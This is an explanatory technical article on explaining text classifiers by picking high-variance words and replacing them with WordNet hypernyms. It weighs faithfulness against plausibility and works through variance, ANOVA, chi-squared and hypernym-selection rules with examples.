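# Explaining text classifiers with WordNet hypernyms of high-variance words

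## Word-level explanations, WordNet and the difference between faithful and plausible

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or assign a news story to one of a dozen topics. People who build or audit such programs often want a short account of what the program associates with each class. One way to produce it is to pick out the words whose use varies most among the documents of a class, then look them up in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups English words by meaning, and replace them with a broader term that covers several of them. For example, "poodle" and "dalmatian" become "dog". Linguists call the broader term a hypernym and the narrower one its hyponym. This general procedure has no single author, and several published systems come close to it in different ways.

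Explaining a classifier with a few word classes is appealing mostly because they are easier to read than a list of forty words. Whether those classes accurately describe the classifier is a separate question, and depends on what the classifier computes.

### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

A text classifier takes a text and outputs one number per class, which most users read as a probability. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, illustrates this with sentences from film reviews. Its example classifier correctly gives "we never feel anything for these characters" a probability of 0.95 for the negative class. It gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" only 0.18 for negative, and so wrongly classifies it as positive. An explanation should help with the wrong prediction as much as with the correct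 one.

The simplest classifiers use a bag-of-words model, which throws away word order and keeps only the number of times each word occurs. In the linear version, every word has a weight for every class, and the score of class $c$ for document $d$ is

$$s_c(d) = b_c + \sum_w \theta_{w,c}\, n_w(d)$$

where $n_w(d)$ is the count of word $w$ in the document, $\theta_{w,c}$ is the weight of that word for that class, and $b_c$ is a constant. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by their total turns them into probabilities. Everything the model associates with a class sits in one column of weights, where anyone can read it. Each word also stands alone in this model. Nothing ties the weight of "poodle" to the weight of "corgi", and if "corgi" never occurred in the training documents it has no weight at all. A text full of corgis would then leave the score where it was.

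A fine-tuned language model has no list of word weights to consult. The classic example is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which is now old and small. Its developers first trained a neural network to fill in missing words in a very large body of text. To make a classifier, one trains the network a little further on labelled documents. The network takes in the words in order and represents each one by a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it, so "unfulfilling" need not count for the same amount in every sentence. Because "poodle" and "corgi" appeared in similar surroundings in the original training text, what the network learns from labelled documents about poodles may also carry over to corgis, though how far it does must be tested for each model.

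### From one prediction to a whole class

The internal numbers of a network like BERT mean little to a reader, so researchers compute attributions, which are scores for how much each input word contributed to one prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the document, for instance by masking words, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a small linear model whose weights serve as the scores. SHAP, which is based on game theory, scores each word by its average effect over all combinations of the other words being present or absent. It has to approximate this average because $T$ words have $2^T$ combinations. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from an empty text to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word at each step.

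These methods can be applied to fine-tuned language models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one project that applied LIME to a BERT model for detecting fake news and another that adapted SHAP to a BERT model for the sentiment of tweets. The paper also notes that LIME's scores need not add up to the model's output, and that a word absent from the text can still receive a score. SHAP was meant to fix this, but it requires a decision about what "removing" a word from a sentence means, and there is no agreed answer. Integrated gradients produces scores that add up by construction, but Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which how accurately it explained the model depended on the task. The words looked up in WordNet may therefore already be an imperfect record of what the classifier used, before they are generalised to hypernyms.

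All three methods give local explanations, which explain a single prediction. Madsen and colleagues distinguish these from global explanations, which summarise some aspect of the whole model, and from class explanations, which fall between the two and summarise the model for a single class. Their overview of methods for explaining an already trained model lists five kinds of local explanation and four kinds of global explanation, but only one kind of class explanation, which uses concepts such as film genre.

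In a linear bag-of-words model, the column of weights for a class already explains that class. For BERT, a class explanation has to be built from many local explanations, which requires a rule for which words to keep. Any such rule produces a list of words. The rule could average the attributions over all documents of the class, or count how often a word has the highest attribution in a document. The procedure described above selects words by within-class variance, that is, how much a word's frequency or weight differs between documents in the class.

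### How WordNet arranges words

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985. It groups words that share a sense into sets called synsets, so a word with several senses appears in several synsets. "Board", for example, is in one synset with "plank" and another with "committee" (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993, *Introduction to WordNet*). "Dog" is in eight, according to *Sample usage for wordnet*, part of the documentation for the Python language-processing library NLTK. They include the animal, a frankfurter, a cad, an andiron (a metal support for logs in a fireplace) and the verb meaning to chase. Finding the hypernym of a word in a text requires first deciding which synset matches its meaning there, a task known as sense disambiguation. Even the running example needs this step, because WordNet lists the spotted breed as the second sense of "dalmatian",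 and a program that always takes the first sense would never reach "dog".

Hypernym links run between synsets, not between spellings. Miller and colleagues define them by a test on speakers: one synset is a hyponym of another if native speakers of English accept the sentence "An x is a kind of y". The links chain together, and following them upward from any noun leads eventually to the synset "entity", the root of the noun hierarchy. Cavar (2017) prints the direct hyponyms of "dog", among them "poodle" and "dalmatian", and NLTK gives the chain from "dog" to the top. Put together, the path for "poodle" is:

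> poodle → dog → canine → carnivore → placental → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity

That is fourteen steps, and many of the words along the way are ones nobody would use to describe a poodle. Psychologists have argued that hierarchies like this have a "basic level" somewhere in the middle, where people can list the most distinguishing features of a thing. Descriptions become brief and general above that level, and gain little detail below it. For poodles the basic level is presumably "dog". WordNet does not mark this level, so a program that climbs the chain can't use it to stop at "dog" rather than "placental".

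The usual stopping rule is the lowest common hypernym, the most specific WordNet term that covers every word in a group. For "poodle" and "dalmatian" it is "dog". For "dog" and "cat", NLTK returns "carnivore", which is accurate but an odd label for a class of documents about pets. The more the words differ, the more general their common hypernym tends to be. Bai, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction*, replaced nouns with hypernyms for a different purpose, to train language models, but their examples show how much detail is lost. The lowest common hypernym of "iron" and "magnesium" is "metallic element", but adding "desk" changes it to "physical entity". In one of their sentences, "torch" and "candle" both become "instrumentality". They cut the hierarchy at a fixed depth, counting "entity" as depth 1, and the number of distinct classes for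 the vocabulary of a large Wikipedia collection fell from 9,063 at depth 8 to 3,383 at depth 6 and 145 at depth 4. At depth 1 every noun has the same uninformative label, "entity". The early version of WordNet that Miller and colleagues describe had 25 separate noun hierarchies, with tops such as "artifact" and "food", because the most abstract concepts "carry little semantic information". Later versions joined these hierarchies under "entity".

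WordNet is also less tidy than the word "hierarchy" suggests, because a synset can have more than one parent. A piano is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture, and "dog" has two direct hypernyms, "canine" and "domestic animal". The path through "domestic animal" reaches "animal" in two steps instead of seven, so "dog" is either eight or thirteen steps below the root. Software that needs a single path has to choose one. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), for example, keeps the parent that lies deepest below the root and breaks ties alphabetically. This convention is sensible for computing distances, but it selects "canine" over "domestic animal" without regard to any text or classifier.

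WordNet covers nouns best. Verbs have hypernyms too, but they form many separate hierarchies without a shared root, so two verbs may have no common hypernym. By default, NLTK adds an artificial root above all verbs when it measures how similar two verbs are. Without that root, it finds no path between "hit" and "slap". Adjectives and adverbs have no hypernyms. Augello and McCrae (2025), in *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models*, count 117,659 synsets in Princeton's WordNet and 84,428 hypernym links, all of them between nouns or between verbs. They tried to add links for adjectives, and the attempt suggests that the gap is more than an oversight. Their two annotators agreed that "aware" is a broader term for "lucid" but split on whether "rational" is one for "intelligent", and they discarded 148 of 450 candidate pairs. WordNet omits function words such as "for" and "these" because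 its designers assumed that people store them separately, as part of grammar.

The example classifier got the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" wrong. In WordNet, the nouns "suspense" and "drama" have hypernyms, but the adjectives "handsome" and "unfulfilling", which express the reviewer's opinion, do not. A hypernym explanation of a sentiment classifier will therefore lean towards the subjects of the reviews and away from the opinions in them. This is much less of a problem for classifiers that sort documents by topic.

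The labels also depend on the edition of WordNet, so the same list of words can receive different labels from one year to the next even if the classifier has not changed. Princeton no longer develops WordNet, and a community project, Open English Wordnet, has taken over. According to its *Downloads* page, the 2024 edition added a new verb hierarchy with many new links, and the edition of 31 December 2025 moved proper nouns into a separate resource.

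### Two ways for an explanation to be good

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model uses to decide. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and the problem is explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a reasonable-sounding explanation, and assumes the program actually based its prediction on those reasons.

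Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we can't measure an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether they find it good, or by testing whether it helps them at a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have no connection with how the classifier works. Anyone who could tell that an explanation was faithful would already have to understand the model, and so wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

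Hypernyms are plausible by construction, whether or not they are faithful to the classifier. WordNet links "poodle" to "dog" because English speakers accept that a poodle is a kind of dog, so a reader would find the label "dog" plausible whatever the classifier did. The label also covers many words. Cavar's list has eighteen direct hyponyms of "dog", from "basenji" to "working dog", and several of these have further hyponyms. If the classifier responds to poodles and dalmatians but to none of the others, "dog" is an over-generalisation, because it names a broader class of words than the model responds to. This can easily happen with the linear bag-of-words model, since each word has its own weight. There is more reason to hope that a fine-tuned language model's response spreads to related words, but this isn't guaranteed. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of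 Natural Language Understanding*, found that systems built on language models judged the plausibility of events inconsistently as the terms moved up and down a semantic hierarchy. The experiments go back to 2021 and did not involve document classification, so they are little guide to how large the problem is in a current classifier, but they do show that consistency can't be taken for granted.

Replacing words with word classes may make an explanation easier to read but less true of the model. Madsen and colleagues describe this trade-off in general terms: more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less. They regard this as unavoidable if the aim is to communicate with people at all. They offer the trade-off as a way of organising the field, not as a measurement, and call their own ordering of methods by abstraction approximate. Replacing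 two breeds with "dog" could lose almost no accuracy as a description of one classifier and be plainly false of another. Hypernyms are a good place to study this because WordNet lists the members of each class, so anyone can write down which words a label commits the explainer to and compare them with what the classifier does.

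## From high-variance words to word classes, step by step

Selecting words by variance and replacing words with hypernyms are both old techniques, but no published paper appears to combine them to explain a classifier. The closest is *Text Classification Using Association Rules, Dependency Pruning and Hyperonymization* (2014), whose example uses the same two dog breeds. It selects words by grammatical role, replaces them with WordNet hypernyms, and learns classification rules from the result. It does not use variance, and its hypernyms are input to the classifier rather than an explanation of an existing one. Evidence about the combined procedure therefore has to come from studies of its separate steps, most of which had other purposes.

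### Variance inside a class

Let $x_{w,d}$ be the weight of word $w$ in document $d$. The weight can be a plain count, a count divided by the document's length, or simply 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For a class $c$ with $N_c$ documents, the within-class variance of the word is

$$\mathrm{Var}_c(w) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{d \in c}\left(x_{w,d} - \bar{x}_{w,c}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{x}_{w,c}$ is the word's average weight over the documents of the class.

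Suppose class A holds ten documents about pets and class B holds ten about gardening, and a word's weight is 1 in documents that contain it and 0 in the rest. "Pet" occurs in all ten documents of A and "dog" in five, and neither occurs in B. "Time" occurs in five documents of each class. The variance of a word within a class is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the class's documents that contain the word. In class A, this is 0 for "pet" and 0.25, the highest possible value, for both "dog" and "time". A ranking by variance therefore ranks "time" equal to "dog" and discards "pet", the only word of the three that separates the classes perfectly.

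The example illustrates a general result. When classes are the same size, the variance of a word over the whole collection equals the average variance within the classes plus the variance between the class averages. For "pet" the sum is 0 + 0.25, for "time" it is 0.25 + 0, and for "dog" it is 0.125 + 0.0625. Only the variance between class averages helps to tell the classes apart, so selecting words by their within-class variance relies on the part that doesn't help.

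Data-preparation software does filter words by variance, but it measures variance over the whole collection and removes only the words that hardly vary. scikit-learn's *Feature selection*, part of the documentation of a popular Python library, gives the example of dropping every present-or-absent feature that has the same value in more than 80% of samples. Such features have a variance below 0.16, so the filter would keep all three words. scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_selection.VarianceThreshold*, the reference page for the filter, notes that it ignores the desired outputs, so the words it keeps are not a description of a class.

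TF-IDF can lower the scores of common words like "time", but it doesn't take class into account. It multiplies a word's count by the logarithm of $N/N_w$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $N_w$ is the number that contain the word. "Time" is in 10 of the 20 documents, so its multiplier is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. "Dog" is in five, so its multiplier is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Variance grows with the square of the multiplier, which makes it 0.48 for "dog" and 0.12 for "time". "Dog" scores higher because it is rarer in the collection, not because it belongs to class A. "Weather", which is in three documents of A and two of B, scores 0.40 despite having very little to do with either class. "Pet" still scores 0, because its count is constant and remains constant when multiplied by another constant.

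*Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) measured how much each word's frequency differs from book to book and found that the variance rises as a power of the word's average frequency. Ranking words by unadjusted variance will therefore tend to return the most common words in the language, many of which are function words that WordNet leaves out. Dividing each word's variance by that power of its average frequency removes most of this bias.

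### Two tests that compare classes

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, uses the same two components but divides one by the other. For $K$ classes and $N$ documents its F-statistic is

$$F = \frac{\sum_c N_c\,(\bar{x}_{w,c} - \bar{x}_w)^2 / (K-1)}{\sum_c N_c\,\mathrm{Var}_c(w) / (N-K)}$$

where $\bar{x}_w$ is the word's average over the whole collection. Within-class variance is in the denominator, so it lowers a word's score. For "dog" the sum in the numerator is $10 \times 0.25^2 + 10 \times 0.25^2 = 1.25$, and the sum in the denominator is $10 \times 0.25 + 0 = 2.5$. Dividing the second by 18 gives 0.139, and $F = 1.25/0.139 = 9$. For "time" the numerator is 0. For "pet" the denominator is 0, so F has no finite value, and a program has to treat that as the highest possible score or it will lose its best word.

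The chi-squared test compares the number of documents that contain the word in each class with the number one would expect if word and class were unrelated. It has no trouble with "pet":

| Word | Documents in A | Documents in B | Variance in A | ANOVA F | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 10 | 0 | 0 | no finite value | 20 |
| dog | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 9 | 6.67 |
| time | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

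The two tests rank the words in the same order here, and they always will when the weights record only whether a word is present or absent. Both scores rise with the share of a word's total variance that lies between the classes, which is 0 for "time", one third for "dog" and 1 for "pet". The rankings can differ only when the input is counts or frequencies.

A chi-squared test on counts treats every occurrence of a word as separate evidence, which can make its result badly misleading. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, compared male and female authors in 409 texts of British prose fiction. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's. The chi-squared test on those totals gives a p-value below 0.0001, which looks like strong evidence that men use the name more. But all 408 occurrences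 come from a single text. Welch's t-test, which takes one frequency per text and uses the variance between texts, gives a p-value of 0.44, so the difference could easily be chance.

The men wrote 203 of the texts, so the variance of the count of "Matilda" across those texts is about 816. A name with the same average, scattered at random over texts of equal length, would have a variance of about 2. Selecting words by variance would therefore put "Matilda" near the top of the list for male novelists, among words of similar frequency, because of one book.

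To see how often this happens, Lijffijt and colleagues randomly split 400 texts into two groups of 200, 500 times. Any difference between two such groups is accidental, so a sound test should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the 3,302 words they checked, the chi-squared test failed for 57.6%, including very common words, while the t-test and two other tests that work text by text failed for less than 5%. When they shuffled individual words between the groups instead of whole texts, the chi-squared test stopped producing too many low p-values, which showed that the false alarms had come from words bunching together inside texts.

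Other papers take the same view. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) proposes treating a corpus as a sample of documents rather than of words. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026), a study of research on general relativity, takes the fifty terms that differ most between two sets of documents and applies Welch's test to each, so that a term from one unusual document will fail. In all this work, high variance within a group counts against a word, but in the procedure discussed here it counts in the word's favor.

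It is harder to say how much the choice of test matters for class words. Aghaebrahimian and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards Integration of Statistical Hypothesis Tests into Deep Neural Networks*, selected the most informative words for each class with chi-squared and with ANOVA, then gave them to a small neural network alongside the document. On a hate-speech dataset with three classes, the F1 score (an average of precision and recall) was 91.3% with 100 chi-squared words per class and 89.4% with 100 ANOVA words. With 50 words, the scores were 90% and 89.3%. Aghaebrahimian and Cieliebak write that they don't know why the chi-squared words did better. A gap of two points or less on about 2,500 test documents is weak evidence, and it measures how useful the words are to a network of that period, not how well they explain it. Their finding about list length is perhaps more relevant. Lists of 200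 or 300 words made the network worse, partly because the lists for different classes began to contain similar words.

Their chi-squared lists for a collection of news stories show the kind of words a WordNet step would receive. The sports list includes "season", "league", "team", "cup" and "coach", all good candidates for generalising. The business list has "oil", "stocks" and "profit", but also "quickinfo" and "target", which look like leftovers from the code of web pages. A classifier trained on these stories may well use such leftovers, and anyone auditing it would want to know. But WordNet has no entry for "quickinfo", so the step from words to hypernyms would drop it without reporting it. "Target" does have an entry, and would be replaced by a category of goals or objects. The explanation would be easier to read after this step, but it would no longer include the two most suspicious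 words.

Words that vary within a class can still be useful. Suppose the ten pet documents never use the word "dog" but mention five breeds, each in two documents. Each breed has a within-class variance of 0.16 and an F of only 2.25. Replacing every breed with "dog" gives a term that appears in all ten documents of A and none of B, which is as good as "pet". The breeds vary because they are different examples of the same thing, which their hypernym names. This is presumably the intuition behind combining the two steps. However, "time" has a variance of 0.25, so a short list of high-variance words may leave out the breeds before the program looks up any hypernyms. It makes more sense to compute the hypernyms of all the nouns first and then score the hypernyms. *Text Classification Using WordNet Hypernyms* (Scott, 1998) goes further and trains the classifier itself on hypernyms.

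### The corpus, the predictions and the model

None of the statistics so far involve a classifier. If they are computed from the true class labels, they describe the corpus, and two classifiers trained on it would receive the same explanation even if one had learned nothing.

Grouping the documents by predicted label takes the classifier's outputs into account. For example, a crude classifier that answers A whenever a document contains "dog" and B otherwise assigns five of the twenty documents to A. Recomputed on these predicted labels, F has no finite value for "dog" and is 9 for "pet", which reverses the order found with the true labels. F now ranks "dog", the word the classifier uses, first. But every document in predicted class A contains "dog", so the word's variance within that class is 0. Selecting words by high within-class variance would therefore discard "dog", even though it determines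 every prediction.

Predicted labels still don't separate the effects of words that occur in the same documents. If "leash" occurs in exactly the five documents that contain "dog", it gets the same F. To find out that the classifier ignores "leash", someone has to delete each word separately and see that the prediction changes only when "dog" is removed. Attributions take less work, but have the weaknesses already described. They could also serve as the weights $x_{w,d}$ in the variance formula. In a linear bag-of-words model, a word's contribution to a class is its weight $\theta_{w,c}$ times its count, so the variance of the contribution is $\theta_{w,c}^2$ times the variance of the count. This excludes "leash", whose weight is 0, but also any word that occurs equally often in every document of the class, however large its weight. Methods that collect class keywords from attributions can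 avoid this problem because they don't have to select by variance.

*Label Forensics* (2025) shows how easily a description of a classifier's outputs can be mistaken for a description of the classifier itself. It starts from sentences that represent how a black-box classifier treats a label, and asks a language model for short phrases that sum them up. A second model then decides which of the sentences entail each phrase, and the phrase's score is the share that do. The paper treats phrases with higher scores as more faithful, but that doesn't follow in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of the word, because a phrase can cover all the sentences while naming something the classifier never uses. This kind of score also favours vague phrases, since almost any sentence entails that somebody is talking about something. WordNet labels have the same weakness, because a hypernym always covers at least as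 many words as its hyponyms do.

### Choosing a sense

The simplest way to disambiguate a word is to take its most frequent sense. Bai and colleagues use a version of this rule that ignores the surrounding sentence and takes the most frequent noun sense deep enough in the hierarchy to have a hypernym at the chosen level.

One wrong word sense can ruin a label. If the program reads "dalmatian" as a person from Dalmatia, its lowest common hypernym with "poodle" is "organism" instead of "dog". The damage is worse with "mouse" and "keyboard". If the program reads "mouse" as the computer accessory, their lowest common hypernym is "device", which is a decent label for a class about computers. If it reads "mouse" as the rodent, the hypernym is "whole", WordNet's term for any object that counts as a single unit. A reader couldn't tell from the output whether the cause was a misread word or a strange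 classifier.

Bai and colleagues blame such careless choices of sense for a poor result in one of their experiments. Their language model first predicted the hypernym class of the next word and then the word itself. On the words that had hypernym classes, its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 436, compared with 349 for an ordinary model. Their main method used the same faulty mapping but reached 341. They think the model recovered because the final stage of training used the original words. An explanation has no such stage, so a wrong label reaches the reader uncorrected.

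Disambiguating each word in its sentence would be better, but by this point usually only word counts remain, and they don't show whether "cup" in a sports story meant a trophy or a drinking vessel. The program would have to keep track of where each word occurred, decide its sense at every occurrence, and treat each sense as a separate item from the start, with its own variance.

One can also avoid choosing a single sense by using a hypernym that several senses share. *WordNet-Based Information Retrieval Using Common Hypernyms and Combined Features* (2018) gives the example of "movement", which has more than eleven senses. Three of them share the hypernym "change", so a program that can't decide between those three can use "change" and still be right. For other words, the shared hypernym is too general to be useful. *Improving the Coverage and the Generalization Ability of Neural Word Sense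 Disambiguation* (2018) points out that a mouse is a "physical entity" whether it is the rodent or the computer accessory, so that label can't distinguish the two senses. *Sense Vocabulary Compression through the Semantic Knowledge of WordNet* (2019) sets a limit on how general the hypernym can be. It finds the synset where the hypernym chains of two senses first meet and keeps the synsets just below it, which are the most general ones that still separate the senses. The limit was designed for disambiguation software, but a label above it is a bad sign in an explanation too, because the label would fit even if the word had been misread.

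### Climbing to a fixed level

Once each word has been assigned a sense, the program follows the hypernym links upward until it meets a stopping rule. The simplest rule is a fixed number of steps, but it has a side effect that *Text Classification Using Association Rules, Dependency Pruning and Hyperonymization* mentions in a footnote. If every word moves up one step, "dalmatian" and "poodle" become "dog", but "dog" becomes "canid", so occurrences of "dog" no longer count towards the class "dog". The paper leaves open how to decide, for each word, whether to replace it or keep it.

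Counting down from the root avoids this, since "dog" and "poodle" then end up at the same place. Bai and colleagues count this way, with "entity" as depth 1, and tried five depths on a small language model. Perplexity was 34.5 without hypernyms, 34.54 at depth 4, and 34.29, 34.05, 34.37 and 34.25 at depths 5 to 8. They conclude that depth 6 is best and that this fits their expectation of a middle level. The evidence for depth 6 in particular is weak, though. Their method also leaves very common words unchanged, and moving the cut-off for "very common" between 3,000 and 8,000 occurrences moved perplexity between 34.05 and 34.50, as much as the whole gain from hypernyms. Replacing the common words too had a much larger effect, raising perplexity to 40.1. An explanation might likewise work better if it leaves its most familiar words as they are.

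The best depth for training a language model may not be a good one for readers. On the chain from "poodle" to "entity", depth 6 is "organism". Getting "dog" requires a cut at depth 14, or at depth 9 if the software goes through "domestic animal". At depth 6, "iron" becomes "metallic element" while "desk" becomes "instrumentality", so a single depth gives a precise term in one part of WordNet and a nearly meaningless one in another. Lexicographers divided animals and plants into many more levels than furniture, so labels taken at a fixed depth vary in how specific they are.

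Some of the resulting terms are also words that few people know. *VISIR* (2019), a system for improving image labels, climbs the hypernym hierarchy to a certain level and then deletes hypernyms that return too few Google results, so "ant" keeps "insect" and loses "hymenopteran". It first maps each object class to its correct sense, because "punching bag" can mean a piece of boxing equipment or a person who takes the blame. A familiarity filter would also help class explanations, for instance by removing "placental". It would make the labels more plausible without affecting their faithfulness.

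### The lowest common hypernym

Unlike a fixed depth, the lowest common hypernym adapts to the words. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet_lch* gives "person" for "policeman" and "chef", and "relative" for "kin" and "mother". The result can be one of the input words, so "poodle" and "dog" give "dog", which avoids the footnote's problem with "canid". There may also be more than one lowest common hypernym. For one sense of "body" and "sidereal day", NLTK returns both "attribute" and "measure", so the program or its user must pick one.

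The rule's weakness is that one outlying word can determine the label. "Poodle" and "dalmatian" give "dog", but adding "cat" raises the label to "carnivore". Adding "squirrel" then raises it to "placental", as the documentation of Wn, another Python library for WordNet, shows for "dog" and "squirrel". "Goldfish" raises it to "vertebrate", and finally "leash" raises it to "whole". The label would stay at "whole" even with thirty more dog breeds, because the rule ignores how many words fall under each hypernym.

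Published examples of the rule mostly use two words at a time, whereas a list for a real class has dozens. In the sports list above, "coach" is a person and "season" is a stretch of time, and the only hypernym they share is "entity". So an analyst can't apply the procedure to a whole list and must first sort the words into groups. The choice of groups largely determines the label. Grouping "coach" with "player" or "referee" gives "person" or something more specific, while grouping it with "team" gives a label that is close to useless. Two analysts with the same classifier and the same forty words could therefore reach different explanations without either making a mistake.

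The rule also uses only WordNet, so it can produce a label that doesn't distinguish the classes. If class A is about dogs and class B is about cats, and the list for class A includes a few words for cats, the label for class A is "carnivore", which fits class B just as well.

### Scoring hypernyms against examples

It is possible to let the documents decide how far to climb. Basu, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *EXPLORER*, built a program that plays text-based games, some of which involve tidying a house. It learns rules such as "an apple goes in the fridge" and generalises them through WordNet so that they also work for an orange. Basu and colleagues warn against going too far, since a rule about apples should not end up applying to all living things. They choose among hypernyms by information gain:

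$$IG(R,h) = t\,\left(\log_2 q_{R+h} - \log_2 q_R\right)$$

Here $R$ is the rule so far and $h$ is the hypernym that might be added to it as a condition. The share of covered examples that are positive is $q_R$ without the condition and $q_{R+h}$ with it, and $t$ is the number of positive examples the rule covers both with and without the condition.

In the running example, the positives are the ten pet documents of class A and the negatives are the ten gardening documents of class B. The rule begins empty and covers all twenty, so the second logarithm is $-1$. Suppose eight of the pet documents mention some kind of dog and the other two mention other animals, while five of the gardening documents mention birds or slugs. "Dog" covers eight positives and no negatives, and scores $8 \times (0+1) = 8$. "Animal" covers all ten positives but also five negatives, and scores $10 \times (-0.585+1)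 = 4.15$. "Entity" covers everything and scores 0. Unlike a fixed depth or the lowest common hypernym, the formula penalises labels that are too broad.

But the penalty depends entirely on the negative examples. If class B were about tax law and mentioned no animals, "animal" would cover ten positives and no negatives and score 10, ahead of "dog". "Animal" is fine for telling pets from taxes, but it over-generalises as a description of a classifier that responds to dogs and has never learned about goldfish, and no document in the collection could show this. With no negatives, both logarithms are 0 and every hypernym scores the same. Basu and colleagues mention that their program sometimes has to learn without negatives.

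They compared selecting hypernyms by information gain, going up at most two or three levels, with adding every hypernym up to three levels. Generalising through WordNet usually helped, but information gain had no consistent advantage over adding every hypernym. On the hardest games, with objects the program had not met in training, the score out of 1 was 0.63 without generalisation, 0.83 with every hypernym, and 0.78 or 0.79 with information gain. On easy games with new objects, information gain at three levels and adding every hypernym were practically tied, at 0.92 and 0.91. At medium difficulty, a purely neural player scored 0.73, while the best of the other versions scored 0.64. Places were a particular problem because terms for them are already high in WordNet, and going up one more level made the rules too loose.

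The program's learned rules are easy to read, so anyone can spot the mistakes. Two sensible rules put headgear on the hat rack and dairy products in the fridge, but another puts any "structure" in the fridge, a category that includes buildings in WordNet. That rule had the lowest confidence of those shown, 0.6 out of a possible 2. The confidence score is the rule's success rate plus a term that shrinks as the hypernym gets further from the original word. A class explanation could also print a score next to each label, with low scores for doubtful ones.

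### Scoring hypernyms across classes

*Nominal Class Assignment in Swahili* (Palmieri and Kogkalidis, 2024) comes closest to describing whole classes with WordNet hypernyms, although its classes are grammatical. Every Swahili noun belongs to a noun class, which is a little like a gender, and linguists disagree about how much a noun's meaning determines its class. Palmieri and Kogkalidis took 6,341 dictionary records, kept the nine largest groups, and asked which hypernyms are typical of each.

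They don't choose one sense per noun. A language model compares the English definition of each noun with WordNet's definitions and keeps up to ten similar synsets. The program follows every path from these synsets to the root, and gives a hypernym more weight the more of the noun's paths run through it. A mistaken match then adds a little noise where a single wrong sense would have replaced the right one. Each pair of class $c$ and hypernym $h$ gets the score

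$$\mathrm{wPMI}(c,h) = p(c,h)\,\log_2\frac{p(c,h)}{p(c)\,p(h)}$$

where $p(c,h)$ is the share of all the weight that falls on this pair. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which is positive if the hypernym occurs in the class more often than chance would produce. On its own it gives very high scores to rare hypernyms that happen to fall in one class. Multiplying by $p(c,h)$ corrects for that, and Palmieri and Kogkalidis also drop hypernyms with fewer than ten occurrences.

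The correction favours general terms. For example, suppose class A has half of all the weight. A hypernym with 10% of the weight, all of it in class A, scores $0.1 \times \log_2 2 = 0.1$. A broader hypernym with 40% of the weight scores higher, at $0.267 \times \log_2 1.33 = 0.11$, even though only two thirds of its weight is in class A.

In the Swahili lists, the method does well where a class has a clear theme. The class linguists associate with people and animals gets "person" first, then "organism" and "living thing", and another gets "plant", "vascular plant", "woody plant" and "tree". But "artifact" comes first for four of the nine groups. Palmieri and Kogkalidis point out that three of these four share only two descriptors, "artifact" and "instrumentality", so the full lists of twenty do tell them apart. A reader who sees only the top label would think the groups were the same. "Entity"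 is also a descriptor of several groups, although every noun's hypernym chain leads to it. This is probably because abstract nouns have shorter chains, so the root gets a larger share of their weight. If so, the label reflects the structure of WordNet rather than anything about Swahili.

Palmieri and Kogkalidis also trained a text classifier, a small language model that predicts a noun's class from its English definition. It reached an F1 of 89% on the class of people and animals, but it confused the groups whose top label is "artifact". Of the test nouns in one such group, it assigned about 63 to another and only about 57 to the right one. The classifier was therefore weakest roughly where the hypernym labels were vaguest, which suggests that both reflect the same structure in the data. However, the labels come from the dictionary's classes and do not depend on the classifier. Repeating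 the calculation on the classifier's predictions would be easy, and any change in a hypernym's score would show where the classifier departs from the language it was trained on.

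## Rule classifiers whose conditions are hypernyms

If a classifier takes hypernyms as input, the hypernyms in its explanation are ones it uses, not ones reconstructed afterwards. Scott and Matwin built such a classifier at the University of Ottawa in 1998, and Haralambous and Lenca built another for *Text Classification Using Association Rules, Dependency Pruning and Hyperonymization*. Both learn rules that a person can read and apply by hand, but they use WordNet quite differently, and the difference explains a good deal about when hypernyms help.

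### Counting hypernyms in a document

Scott and Matwin describe each document by its hypernym densities. Their program goes through the collection three times. On the first pass it marks the part of speech of every word. On the second it looks up all the nouns and verbs in WordNet and lists the synsets that contain them, together with the hypernyms of those synsets. It drops any synset that occurs fewer than $0.05N$ times in a collection of $N$ documents, so in a collection of 249 messages a synset needs at least 13 occurrences to survive. On the third pass it computes the density of each remaining synset $s$ in each document $d$:

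$$\mathrm{density}(s,d) = \frac{n_s(d)}{|d|}$$

where $n_s(d)$ is the number of times the synset occurs and $|d|$ is the number of words in the document. A word counts as an occurrence of its own synset and of every hypernym up to $h$ steps above it. The user sets $h$, the height of generalisation. At $h=0$ the program only merges synonyms, and with no limit on $h$ it counts every hypernym up to the root.

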